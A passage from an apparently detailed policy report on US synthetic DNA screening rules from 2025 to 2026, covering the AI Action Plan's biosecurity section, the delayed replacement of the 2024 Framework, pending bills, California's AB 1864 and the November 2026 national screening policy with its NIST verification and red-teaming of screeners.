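Hopkins worries that a design model might help someone create a virus that evades existing vaccines. She wants CAISI to treat a very small number of biological models as comparable to frontier systems. CAISI would select them by training data, computing power, range of uses and ability to work with other models, then offer to test them under voluntary agreements. Her proposal avoids the main fault of a fixed threshold, but developers could still refuse testing.

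The plan does more to encourage biological AI than to control it. It recommends that agencies explore a programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands, partly to train future biological models. It also recommends quality standards for biological training data and incentives for researchers to publish more datasets. Researchers would not have to disclose sensitive data, and agencies would build secure systems for restricted federal data, but the sequencing programme has no exception for pathogens.

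This omission matters because the National Academies had identified a shortage of suitable viral data as a major obstacle to designing a virus. Hopkins recommends excluding potential pandemic pathogens from the programme, or requiring researchers to prove who they are before using the riskiest data. She also questions whether the United States should publish such data if adversaries could train models on it.

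The plan's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, raises a similar concern. The plan leaves the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and makes no exception for models with dangerous biological capabilities. CAISI might discover such a capability only after thousands of people had downloaded the model.

In July 2026, the administration issued a policy on high-risk research that partly addressed AI in biological research (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in an opinion article that the policy would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting such work. The policy could cover some scientists who use biological AI models, but it does not restore the lost duty on AI developers.

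### Reception

Biosecurity specialists welcomed the section. Hopkins thought it important that the plan recognised screening as a defence against AI-enabled biological risks, and CSIS agreed that biosecurity belonged in national security strategy. Hopkins was not neutral, since her centre had recommended several of the measures. Much of her guide covers what agencies would still have to do to make the measures work.

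Funding is a weakness of the section, which is titled "Invest in Biosecurity". NIST and CAISI would do much of the technical work, yet the administration had proposed cutting their budgets. The plan could not appropriate money, but it could have recommended that the White House request it from Congress.

Another criticism is that the plan relies too much on screening and testing. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, made this point about the 2026 Policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*. She noted that people can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. Her argument applies equally to the plan's biosecurity section, which includes neither, and is a good reason to add them without reducing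 screening.

Critics of the plan as a whole had other priorities. Biometric Update's *White House AI action plan charts high-stakes path to global dominance*, for example, raised concerns about AI safety, civil liberties and privacy.

Some supporters of screening wanted to go well beyond the plan. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling on Congress to make screening mandatory. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

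### What agencies had carried out by December 2026

Akin Gump reported that Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, which meant by July 2026 at the latest, but the biosecurity section took longer.

The House Science Committee called Kratsios as the only witness for a hearing on the plan on 14 January 2026. Its briefing paper for the hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (House Science Committee, 2026), describes progress on several other recommendations, such as the National Science Foundation's offer of up to $100 million for a network of laboratories that scientists can operate remotely. For DNA screening, the paper mentions only a bill, approved by the committee in 2024 and again in 2025, that would direct NIST to support technical standards. This suggests that the administration had little progress to report on biosecurity almost six months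 after the plan's release, although the paper was not a full audit.

There were smaller signs of activity. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) noted that screening also appeared in the White House memo on research priorities for the 2027 budget. Such a memo can influence agencies' funding requests, but it does not require anyone to screen orders. In June 2026, eleven months after the plan, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to OSTP to ask whether the government was considering tighter rules on DNA synthesis and whether it needed new powers from Congress.

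On 5 November 2026, the White House issued the 2026 Policy, which addresses the plan's screening action. NTI reports that NIST will verify screening tools and test suppliers, and that funding recipients face penalties for violations. This is broadly the enforcement the plan recommended, although the policy will not take full effect until October 2027. The policy's legal basis is Executive Order 14292, which would have required a new framework even without the plan, though the plan may have strengthened the case for strict enforcement.

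CAISI was already evaluating models when the plan came out. In October 2025, CAISI ordered new chemical and biological tests from Signature Science, which closely fits the third action.

It is unclear whether the customer data-sharing mechanism exists. The House committee's briefing paper does not mention it. NTI describes a different arrangement under the 2026 Policy, in which verified screening tools report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. An investigator who received reports from several suppliers might notice a pattern, but this would not let suppliers warn each other.

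Some evidence suggests that the problem remained unsolved. 王 reports that in November 2026 Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had helped to test suppliers with disguised influenza orders, still saw a risk that someone could buy many short pieces from different companies and join them. The 2026 Policy does not require screening for pieces under 50 letters, so suppliers would need some other way to connect the purchases.

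## The delayed replacement of the screening rules, May 2025 to November 2026

The 90-day deadline in Executive Order 14292 passed on 3 August 2025 with no new screening framework. The replacement is dated 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. In the meantime, suppliers and researchers had to decide for themselves whether the 2024 Framework still applied.

### Whether the 2024 Framework still applied

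Some experts thought the May order had ended the Framework's requirements. In June 2026 Epstein and colleagues wrote that it had "countermanded" the funding conditions and left what would come next uncertain. The order's wording partly supports this reading, because it told agencies to require purchases from suppliers that followed the new version, and no new version existed until November 2026.

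After the August deadline, the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* reported that several organisations had stopped implementing the screening rules until they heard more.

The case that the Framework continued is stronger. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* noted that the May order did not explicitly rescind it. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, likewise interpreted the order as adding enforcement to the existing Framework.

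The NIH's actions are more persuasive evidence than either commentary. The agency treated Biden's dual-use research policy as finished but his 2024 Framework as still in force. Two days after the order, the NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) rescinded the agency's earlier notice on dual-use research, citing it by number, but the Arms Control Association reported that the NIH had announced it was adhering to the 2024 Framework.

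In a November 2024 letter, the Energy Department had told its grants officers how to apply the Framework. The letter, *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), cites Biden's Executive Order 14110 as a reference, but under its own expiry clause it "remains in effect until superseded or canceled". Neither the revocation of the order nor the missed deadline superseded or canceled the letter.

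A notice from ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, fits both readings. The notice, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said that agencies "will revise or replace" the framework and described the framework's requirements in the past tense. It did not explain what researchers should do in the meantime.

The Framework seems to have remained in force on paper until its replacement, at least at agencies that had put it into their award terms. "Countermanded" therefore describes the practical effect better than the legal one. A laboratory with one grant from the NIH and another from an agency that had said nothing could reasonably have been unsure which rules governed a DNA order. There is no public sign that any agency penalised a researcher for using a supplier that did not screen. Academic testing had already shown that voluntary screening left gaps, so a condition that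 nobody visibly enforced was a poor substitute for the "verifiable" system promised in the executive order.

Makers of benchtop synthesizers had a harder problem, because they design their machines well before they sell them. The Framework called for built-in sequence screening from October 2026, but companies could not know whether that requirement would survive. The Arms Control Association called export controls the only consistently applied regulation of these machines. Those controls cover equipment that can make DNA more than 1,500 letters long, while the newer enzyme-based machines the association described could make about 120.

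### The change due on 13 October 2026

The Framework's stricter rules on short orders and sequences of concern were due on 13 October 2026, and no agency seems to have cancelled them.

Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) wrote in the legal news service Law360 that the standard was about to shift from what a sequence resembles to what it does. He warned that companies would have to catch dangerous sequences even if nothing similar was on a government list. He added that the guidance meant to make this workable had not appeared.

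Ram described the duty more strictly than the Framework does. The Framework only asks suppliers to "make efforts" to screen for the additional sequences. But his complaint about the guidance was fair. Without an agreed list, two careful companies could reach different conclusions about the same gene, and neither could be confident that it complied.

If the Framework was still in force, its stricter rules applied for 23 days before the White House replaced it. That was too little time for agencies to learn whether suppliers had adopted the rules.

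### Reasons for the delay

The White House does not seem to have publicly explained why the replacement took so long. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, gives the most direct explanation. It wrote that the administration had promised something bigger and more enforceable, but that biosecurity then largely "fell off their radar". This is a commentator's impression, and the newsletter cites no official.

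OSTP's companion policy on dangerous research came out almost eleven months late, and OSTP does not seem to have published the strategy for laboratories without federal money, which was due by 1 November 2025. These delays are some evidence that the screening rules were also late because OSTP lacked time, people or interest, although the AI Action Plan's section on screening suggests that interest had not disappeared.

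Staff departures could have had the same effect, but no public record connects a particular departure to the missed deadline. The task was also difficult. EBRC, the engineering biology consortium, had estimated that a fair test of customer screening would take 12 to 18 months to build, so 90 days was probably never enough for a framework that checked everything suppliers did. OSTP could still have issued an interim version or confirmed that the old one applied.

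On 24 June 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff (2026), a Democrat, wrote to OSTP that more than 400 days had passed since the order and that it was unclear whether a new framework existed. He asked for the framework's status and expected release date, and whether existing oversight was enough to prevent AI from contributing to new biological weapons. He also asked which agencies were best equipped to oversee DNA sales and whether Congress should create a new one. He requested written answers by 17 July, but OSTP does not seem to have published any.

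On 16 July, the day before that deadline, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reported the same difficulty, stating that its analysts had "not been able to determine" whether OSTP had revised or replaced either policy. It is remarkable that the office that briefs Congress could not tell which rules were current.

Twelve days later, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) notified grantees of the new research policy. According to a November update from the Congressional Research Service, the policy covers plans to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including the development of biological design models, unless a country or other entity of concern takes part. The screening rules took another three months.

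### The bills in Congress

Senator Ed Markey's 2023 bill would have required HHS to regulate gene synthesis, and two other bills from 2023 and 2024 would have supported screening, but none became law. During the delay, members of Congress pursued three more bills, and California passed its own law.

| Measure | Who is covered | Main requirement | Penalties | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 (Cotton and Klobuchar) | Anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or machines that make it, to people in the United States | Screen sequences and customers, subject to audits and surprise tests | Up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company | Senate Commerce Committee |
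| H.R. 10197 | Synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce, according to its title | Improve the security of synthesis | Not described in public summaries | House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| H.R. 3029 (Salinas and McCormick) | NIST | Research on screening, with support for standards | None | Passed the House on 20 July 2026 |
| California AB 1864 (Berman) | Suppliers and machine makers that produce in California or sell to customers there | Follow the 2024 Framework and publish an attestation | Up to $5,000 a day | Signed on 30 September 2026 |

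S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would change the most. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for suppliers, including foreign ones with American customers. Commerce would keep a list of sequences of concern, with a fast procedure for adding new ones, and review its rules at least every two years.

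A company that received an order containing part of a listed sequence would have to check the buyer and be able to send privacy-protected details of the order to a central system. If another company had received an order for the missing part, the system could connect the two orders. The AI Action Plan had recommended something similar but gave nobody the power to make suppliers take part.

Under the bill, auditors would review how a supplier had handled past orders and customers, and testers would place disguised orders at random intervals. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem. After that, it could lose its certified status, and the Attorney General could sue it. Executive Order 14292 instead penalizes the researchers and universities that buy from suppliers. The bill's approach is better because suppliers do the screening and can correct it.

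The bill would also require anyone who receives federal funds to buy only from compliant suppliers. Its rules would replace any voluntary federal guidance on screening. It has no clause overriding state laws.

Another section would create a "governance sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and oversight methods. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes this as a place to experiment without fear of immediate penalties, but the bill as introduced contains no exemption from penalties.

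S. 3741 had the support of several companies it would regulate. Senator Cotton's office listed Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among its backers. But PolicySoup's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a legislative tracking page, still showed the bill in committee in June 2026, and it does not seem to have advanced since.

According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026), the House bill was introduced much later, on 31 August 2026. It appears to be the bill that ChinaTalk attributes to Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan and describes as narrower than the Senate's. Its title refers to interstate and foreign commerce, which suggests that it would apply beyond federally funded buyers, as S. 3741 would.

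The NIST standards bill advanced the furthest because it required the least. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026) would have NIST study how to make screening more accurate, protect databases of dangerous sequences, and check whether suppliers meet a standard. NIST would also bring together companies, universities, non-profits and customers, and report their findings to Congress within 18 months of the group's first meeting. The bill authorises $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031, taken from money already authorised for NIST's laboratories, so it would not increase the agency's total.

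The *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* would not require suppliers to screen anything. The House took it up under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority and that leaders generally reserve for uncontroversial bills (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate does not seem to have passed it by December 2026. The research would still be useful, because a mandate needs a fair way to tell good screening from bad.

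### California's law

California put the 2024 Framework into state law five weeks before the White House replaced it. GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) reproduces the final text, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Most California laws take effect on the following 1 January.

The law adopts the Framework as OSTP revised it in September 2024, and later federal changes do not apply unless the state legislature adopts them. A draft would have let the state health department switch to newer federal rules, but legislators removed that power. The Biden administration wrote the Framework as a condition of federal funding, but the law makes it a legal duty in California, the most populous state, even when the buyer has no federal money.

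California's law also makes everything the Framework says a supplier "should" do a requirement. The rules due in October 2026, including 50-letter screening, will apply in California from 13 October 2027. That gives companies another year, but the state's rules won't cover shorter orders until then.

Unlike the Framework, the law carries a fine, and legislators raised the maximum from $1,000 to $5,000 a day. A company that broke the law for a full year could owe about $1.8 million. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. But the law shares the Framework's main weakness because it doesn't provide for audits or test orders, so the Attorney General would have to find out about careless screening some other way.

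Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in 2021. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), he objected that the health department would have had to charge companies fees before the programme existed, and he questioned whether a patchwork of state and federal rules suited an international problem. AB 1864 avoids the first objection because it creates no programme, but the second still applies because suppliers now face one set of rules for California and another for federally funded customers.

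The committee also considered whether the law might violate the Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate trade. It thought the law probably did not, because it treats companies inside and outside California alike and serves a legitimate local interest.

### Why a statute would be harder to undo

A president can revoke an executive order alone, even on the first day in office, as Trump did with Executive Order 14110. Repealing a statute requires a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and either the president's signature or a veto override.

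A statutory deadline could also have let someone harmed by the delay ask a judge to order OSTP to act. Executive orders normally state that they create no rights enforceable in court, so OSTP could miss the deadline in its order without legal consequences. Even under a statute, plaintiffs would have had to show that the delay injured them, and judges often give agencies more time.

Legislation could also cover people who don't take federal money. The Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond the programme for certain listed pathogens and toxins. ARI (2025) recommended that Congress clarify that agencies could regulate DNA synthesis, including benchtop machines, under the laws behind that programme or similar ones. Without this clarification, a rule for private buyers could be challenged in court.

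A hostile administration could still weaken a screening statute. Under S. 3741, Commerce could shorten the list of sequences, the Attorney General could decline to sue, and Congress could decline to fund the audits. But Commerce would have to "establish and maintain" the rules. Changing them would normally require a public proposal and comments, so companies would at least know which version was in force.

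The case for legislation remained after the November 2026 policy. NTI argued that the executive branch had designed a workable system for federally funded science, and that Congress could extend it to everyone else using text already written. The Congressional Research Service listed putting the policy into law as an option for the Congress that meets in January 2027. Any of the three federal bills that Congress has not passed by then will lapse.

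### The cost to small suppliers

The main practical objection to mandatory screening is that small companies would struggle to pay for it. Each supplier needs screening software, secure records and someone qualified to examine flagged orders, and a large company can spread those costs over many more sales. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company that screens, acknowledges in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the work is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue.

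Gammack reaches the opposite conclusion to the objectors, arguing that voluntary rules penalise careful companies because a competitor that skips screening can win the order. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) makes the same argument but calls the cost modest. A universal rule would remove this disadvantage, but some companies would still find compliance harder to afford than others.

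ChinaTalk replies that the cost of screening is falling. IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, provides a baseline tool for checking sequences. Checking customers costs more, but the newsletter cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which argues that AI could cut that cost to a small fraction of the price of a typical gene. The newsletter also dismisses the fear that Chinese competitors would pull ahead, noting that ordering DNA takes days and developing a drug takes years.

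The newsletter adds that companies with about 80% of global capacity already screen. That figure matches a 2017 estimate by the industry's consortium, so it may be out of date. It also doesn't show how many small firms screen, because a few large companies could account for most of the capacity. A British estimate is that each £1 spent on screening avoids £3.50 in losses to society as a whole, but a small supplier would pay for the screening without receiving that saving.

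S. 3741 offers more practical help. Suppliers could speed up orders from universities with good records and skip customer checks for clearly harmless products. They could also ask the government for help with ambiguous results, which would be most useful to a company without its own experts. The bill has no exemption for small suppliers. That is sensible, because an attacker would look for an exempt supplier, but a $750,000 penalty that a large company could absorb might put a small one out of business.

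Large companies could also shape the rules to suit themselves. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator, among the main policy challenges. The firms backing S. 3741 already screen, so they would gain if expensive rules drove out smaller competitors. Commerce could limit this risk by testing whether suppliers catch dangerous orders and letting them choose cheap software that passes.

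## The national screening policy of November 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) on 5 November 2026. This 2026 Policy carries out the screening clause of Executive Order 14292. It keeps the central idea of the 2024 Framework, that federally funded researchers should buy DNA from suppliers that screen. NIST will now test the suppliers, which previously vouched for their own screening.

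The requirements take effect in phases over 340 days, according to 王, so the last should start around 11 October 2027. NTI also expects the policy to be fully in effect that month.

### Who has to comply

The policy requires recipients and subrecipients of federal life-science funding to buy their synthetic DNA and RNA, and any benchtop synthesizers, from certified "Adherent Suppliers". A subrecipient is an organisation that gets part of another organisation's grant, such as a small college that runs one experiment for a larger university.

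*Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, explains that the 2024 Framework attached its condition to purchases made with federal life-science money. This left it unclear whether a federally funded laboratory had to meet the condition when it used private money. NTI describes the new duty as falling on the recipient, which suggests that a funded laboratory could no longer use a donation to buy DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen. That would be the more sensible rule, since the source of the money doesn't change the risk from the DNA. Agencies' grant terms will have to settle whether the duty covers private money.

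For researchers, the Framework was already a funding condition on paper, so 王 overstates the change by presenting the policy as turning a voluntary practice into a mandatory one. Drew Endy of Stanford University described the change more accurately when he welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening.

### What suppliers have to do

An Adherent Supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

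The supplier has to screen its orders with a tool (a "screener") that NIST has verified. The Framework let suppliers write their own software or use a commercial or free tool, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The Center told suppliers to apply NIST's standards "where available", but NIST had not finished those standards when the funding condition began, so in practice each supplier judged its own software.

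The Framework was due to adopt the same 50-letter minimum on 13 October 2026. If the new policy introduces it in one of its later phases, it will apply to federally funded buyers up to a year later than the Biden administration planned. California's 50-letter rule starts on 13 October 2027, so the state and federal requirements could take effect for suppliers in the same week.

Customer checks are harder to standardise than sequence checks. Software can compare two sequences the same way every time, but someone has to judge whether a new company with a plausible website is real. The policy's full timetable is about 11 months, shorter than EBRC's 2025 estimate of how long it would take to develop a fair test of customer screening. NIST may have made progress since then, but the schedule is still tight.

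Under the reporting rules, the verified screener will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier will still report any concern it can't resolve. A careless or dishonest supplier could therefore no longer keep a flagged order to itself. NIST will set common timelines and procedures, and NTI counts this arrangement among the policy's strengths.

The second route could also produce many reports on harmless orders. If a screener wrongly flags 1% of harmless orders, a supplier that handles 10,000 of them a month would generate 100 false alarms, and the FBI would receive them all unless someone filtered them first. The number of false alarms will depend largely on what NIST decides counts as a flagged order. If the threshold is too low, investigators may stop reading the reports closely.

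The eight-year record-keeping rule restores the period set in HHS's 2010 guidance. It mainly affects suppliers outside the industry's consortium, whose members already keep records that long.

### How NIST will check the screening

NIST's main tasks under the policy are to write the standards for screening and verification, to maintain the list and algorithm that determine which sequences are of concern, and to red-team both screeners and suppliers by trying to get worrying orders past the checks.

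NIST can build on the monthly baseline tests it began in August 2025 with three partners: IBBIS and SecureDNA, two non-profits that develop screening tools, and MITRE, a non-profit that does technical work for the government. Each partner receives 1,000 sequences, of which a screener should flag 200 and pass 200. The other 600 are ungraded. A DNA supplier can obtain the set and label the sequences with its own software.

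Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of screening tools, in which NIST built a test set from current screening recommendations and sent it, without the answers, to the tools' developers. Every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences it should have flagged (its sensitivity) and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly (its accuracy). On a set with 200 sequences to flag and 200 to pass, such a tool would miss fewer than ten dangerous sequences and make fewer than twelve mistakes in all.

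These are good results, but the test covered only baseline screening. Real orders include stranger sequences than the test did, and a customer with bad intentions would choose a less obvious one. The scores also don't measure how well a supplier checks its customers.

Laird and colleagues found that disagreements between tools mostly came from one tool differing from the rest, either because its developers defined a sequence of concern differently or because its algorithm worked differently. A common definition should remove the first kind of disagreement.

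The 2026 Policy's central list is meant to do that, and it also addresses Ram's complaint about missing guidance. NIST decides which sequences are of concern, and suppliers apply its decisions. NIST could update the list as scientists learn more, without waiting for the White House to rewrite the policy. But screeners that use the same list will all share its mistakes, so the red-teaming needs to look for dangerous sequences that the list leaves out.

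The companion policy on dangerous research, dated 20 July 2026, took the opposite approach. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes its move from a system that relied mostly on lists to a broader assessment of risk. The two approaches are compatible because a university committee can weigh an experiment's purpose, while software that handles thousands of orders needs something definite to compare them with.

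Red-teaming suppliers goes beyond the proficiency test that EBRC had proposed as a first step. It is closer to what Weathers requested for ARI in July 2025, and it revives the stress tests that Homeland Security never carried out under Executive Order 14110. It could also give the public its first official measure of how suppliers perform under realistic conditions. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, has a 2030 goal of 90% of suppliers correctly identifying sequences of concern in such tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants to avoid disclosures that would help an attacker find a weak supplier, so NIST will have to choose carefully what it publishes. Overall figures would probably be safer than results for named companies.

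The agency may also need to rearrange its partnerships. Tool developers helped run a voluntary exercise, and this did little harm. But once suppliers can use only screeners that pass, developers should not see the questions in advance.

NIST's work on international standards could help spread parts of the policy abroad. It contributed to ISO 20688-1, a 2020 standard for short pieces of DNA and RNA, and to the 2024 standard for longer ones. A third part, which would standardise sequence screening, is under consideration. In August 2026 *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* recommended aligning US rules with ISO standards and expanding the US industry of independent screening companies. The policy's demand for verified screeners should help that industry, since a small supplier may find it easier to hire a verified screener than to get its own software to pass NIST's tests.

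### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Screening only DNA orders would miss DNA that a laboratory makes on its own benchtop synthesizer. Under the 2026 Policy, a new machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. A machine can work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has verified.

NTI describes the Framework, by contrast, as covering the sale of the machines. This slightly overstates the difference, because the Framework had also called for manufacturers to build in sequence screening by October 2026. The new policy adds outside control over each job, so a manufacturer can no longer install screening software of its own choice and declare that the machine complies.

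The rule applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the many machines already in laboratories can still be misused. 王 reports that the policy encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines. The problem should shrink as old machines wear out, but that could take years. A laboratory with a working machine has little reason to replace it with one that is harder to use. A federal subsidy for trade-ins would speed up replacement.

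This part of the policy may also have the fewest people working on it. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary for their 2030 goals but know of nobody working on the problem full time.

### One order under the old and new rules

Suppose a university laboratory with an NIH grant is developing a vaccine against a virus on the federal control list. It orders a 1,200-letter gene for one of the virus's surface proteins and a 90-letter piece of DNA for a diagnostic test.

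In summer 2025, a researcher following the 2024 Framework would first look for a supplier that had attested to following it. She could check the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*. The supplier may have used the CDC's attestation template or written its own attestation.

The supplier runs the gene through software of its choice, which checks 1,001 overlapping windows of 200 letters. The closest match is the regulated virus. The supplier therefore has to check that the researcher has a legitimate use for the sequence, unless it decides that the sequence poses no known risk. It confirms her post at the university, asks about the project and ships the gene. The 90-letter piece is too short for the sequence check, so the supplier only confirms who is buying it. The supplier keeps its screening records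 for three years. If it had skipped the sequence check, probably nobody outside the company would have noticed.

By late October 2027, the 2026 Policy requires the researcher to confirm that the company is an Adherent Supplier. A NIST-verified screener now checks both pieces using NIST's list and algorithm. If these identify the gene as a sequence of concern, the screener flags it and reports the order to the federal authorities. The supplier verifies the researcher as before and ships the gene if it is satisfied. If it still has doubts, it reports those too. The supplier must keep the records until at least October 2035.

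The researcher might notice little difference, apart from a longer wait if the supplier needs more information about her. But the FBI would now know about the order, and NIST could have tested the software and the company that handled it.

If a researcher bought a gene from an uncertified company because it was cheaper, she and her university would risk the penalties that Executive Order 14292 introduced, including a funding ban of up to five years.

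If the laboratory had a new benchtop machine, she could try to make the gene there instead, but the machine would have to send the job to a verified screener and wait for permission.

### Comparison with the 2024 Framework

| Subject | 2024 Framework | 2026 Policy | Inherited or new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Purchases with federal life-science money | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life-science funding | Inherited, perhaps broader |
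| Proof of screening | Supplier's attestation | NIST verifies screeners and red-teams screeners and suppliers | New |
| Length of orders | 200 letters or more, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 letters or more | Inherited |
| Sequence standard | Closest match to a regulated agent, with function added from October 2026 | A list and algorithm that NIST maintains | New method |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Checks on buyers, with built-in screening due in October 2026 | New machines refuse any job without a verified screener's permission | Inherited aim, stricter control |
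| Reporting | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screeners also report flagged orders directly | Partly new |
| Records | Three years | At least eight years | Return to the 2010 guidance |
| Penalties | Non-compliant suppliers lose federally funded customers | Buyers also risk their funding, a ban of up to five years and False Claims Act liability | New to screening |

Most of the goals in the table come from the Biden administration or earlier, but the means of enforcing them are largely new. The Trump administration assigned testing to a federal agency and added penalties that a university would take seriously.

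### Whether the policy deals with AI

王's report on the policy opens with the fear that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to produce, but neither that report nor NTI's summary describes a clause on AI or AI-designed sequences. NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences. This suggests that the policy does not address such sequences, although Congress sometimes writes existing practice into law.

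The policy could still protect against such sequences without naming them, because NIST can include them in its red-teaming and adjust its algorithm when screeners miss them. The general aim also predates the recent evidence on AI. In 2023, HHS recommended ways to identify sequences designed to get around the lists of regulated organisms.

The risk is that NIST treats these tests as optional. Monrad and colleagues, who fund screening, warn that the growing abilities of AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate until developers update them. They concede that screening could one day become less robust than they had hoped. Verification in 2027 would therefore have limited value unless NIST repeated it. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* similarly argues that someone has to pay for regular updates and check that suppliers use them.

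### What experts thought of it

Phie Jacobs covered the policy for *Science* in an article that Homeland Security Newswire lists as *To Deter Bioterrorism, U.S. Imposes New Rules on Ordering Synthetic DNA*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy deserved credit and would make DNA harder to misuse, but he found some of its key wording vague. Monrad and colleagues called it a "big step" that left some problems unsolved. They have a stake in screening, since Sentinel Bio has campaigned for it and Tessa Alexanian, who joined Sentinel Bio to lead this work, had spent years building an open-source screening tool.

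The most serious limitation is that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Agencies are supposed to implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no detail or enforcement to support this aim. A supplier with both covered and private customers may decide to screen everyone, and Esvelt hopes that many will. This seems likely for sequence checks, because a company that already sends half its orders through a verified screener would save little by leaving out the rest. The temptation to skip private buyers is greater for customer checks, which take staff time.

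A supplier that sells only to private customers has much less reason to take part. The policy's preamble acknowledges that careful companies are at a disadvantage, but an uncertified company can still undercut certified ones for private orders. Only legislation like the bills in Congress would end that advantage.

Gronvall also objected that the policy applies only within the United States. It can reach some foreign suppliers through their American customers, but it doesn't cover purchases made entirely abroad. Any national rule has this limit, so the objection is a better argument for diplomacy than against the policy.

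Funding is a more immediate worry. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubted that the agency would get enough to do so much work in so little time. A shortfall would be serious because no supplier can fully qualify if NIST has verified no screeners by October 2027. Agencies would then have to postpone the rule, grant exceptions or leave researchers with nowhere to buy DNA. If NIST has verified only a few screeners, they could charge high prices, and small suppliers might have to wait months for a test.

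A later administration could also easily reverse or revise the policy. The text calls for a review at least every four years, so the first is due by November 2030, when another president will be in office. A revision would change less if more suppliers had made verified screening a routine part of their business by then, but nothing would oblige them to continue it.

### The first weeks

Neither NIST nor the main funding agencies seem to have published instructions for carrying out the policy by December 2026. A month is a short time for this kind of work, and the July policy on dangerous research gave agencies up to 120 days to issue guidance, Mondaq reports.

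That earlier timetable adds to the burden on universities. The 120 days ran out in the second half of November, just after the screening policy appeared. The July policy already required universities to assess all their life-science research, set up a new review structure, appoint a responsible official and train researchers every year. Esvelt expects the screening rules to create much more work for biosafety officers, who will often be handling the July requirements too.

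Some existing grants still contain the 2024 Framework's purchasing condition. Until the new rules take effect, a cautious laboratory would therefore keep buying from suppliers that have attested to the Framework and ask them whether they plan to become Adherent Suppliers. Suppliers can't give a firm answer until NIST publishes its standards.

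## Which groups had influence that lasted

AI companies, DNA suppliers, biosecurity specialists and critics of risky laboratory work all asked for parts of the policy in place in December 2026. Their requests alone do not show which of these groups influenced it.

### Why survival is weak evidence of influence

A provision may survive a change of government because a group defended it. It may also survive because it burdened powerful groups so little that nobody attacked it, because officials continued it, or because several groups wanted it and no single group's support was decisive.

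Drafts and meeting records would best distinguish these explanations, but almost none are public, so outsiders mostly have to compare dated requests with later texts. A match is weak evidence of influence if a group asked the government to keep doing what it already did, and stronger evidence if the request was unusual and earlier policy contained nothing like it.

The provisions that lapsed are useful evidence too. If public defence mattered most, provisions with public defenders should have done better than equally burdensome ones without them. If burden mattered most, anything that burdened a powerful group should have lapsed even with defenders. If officials mattered most, wording should pass from one document to the next, and work should stall when the officials responsible leave or are too busy. If a coalition was necessary, provisions with a single supporter should have fared badly.

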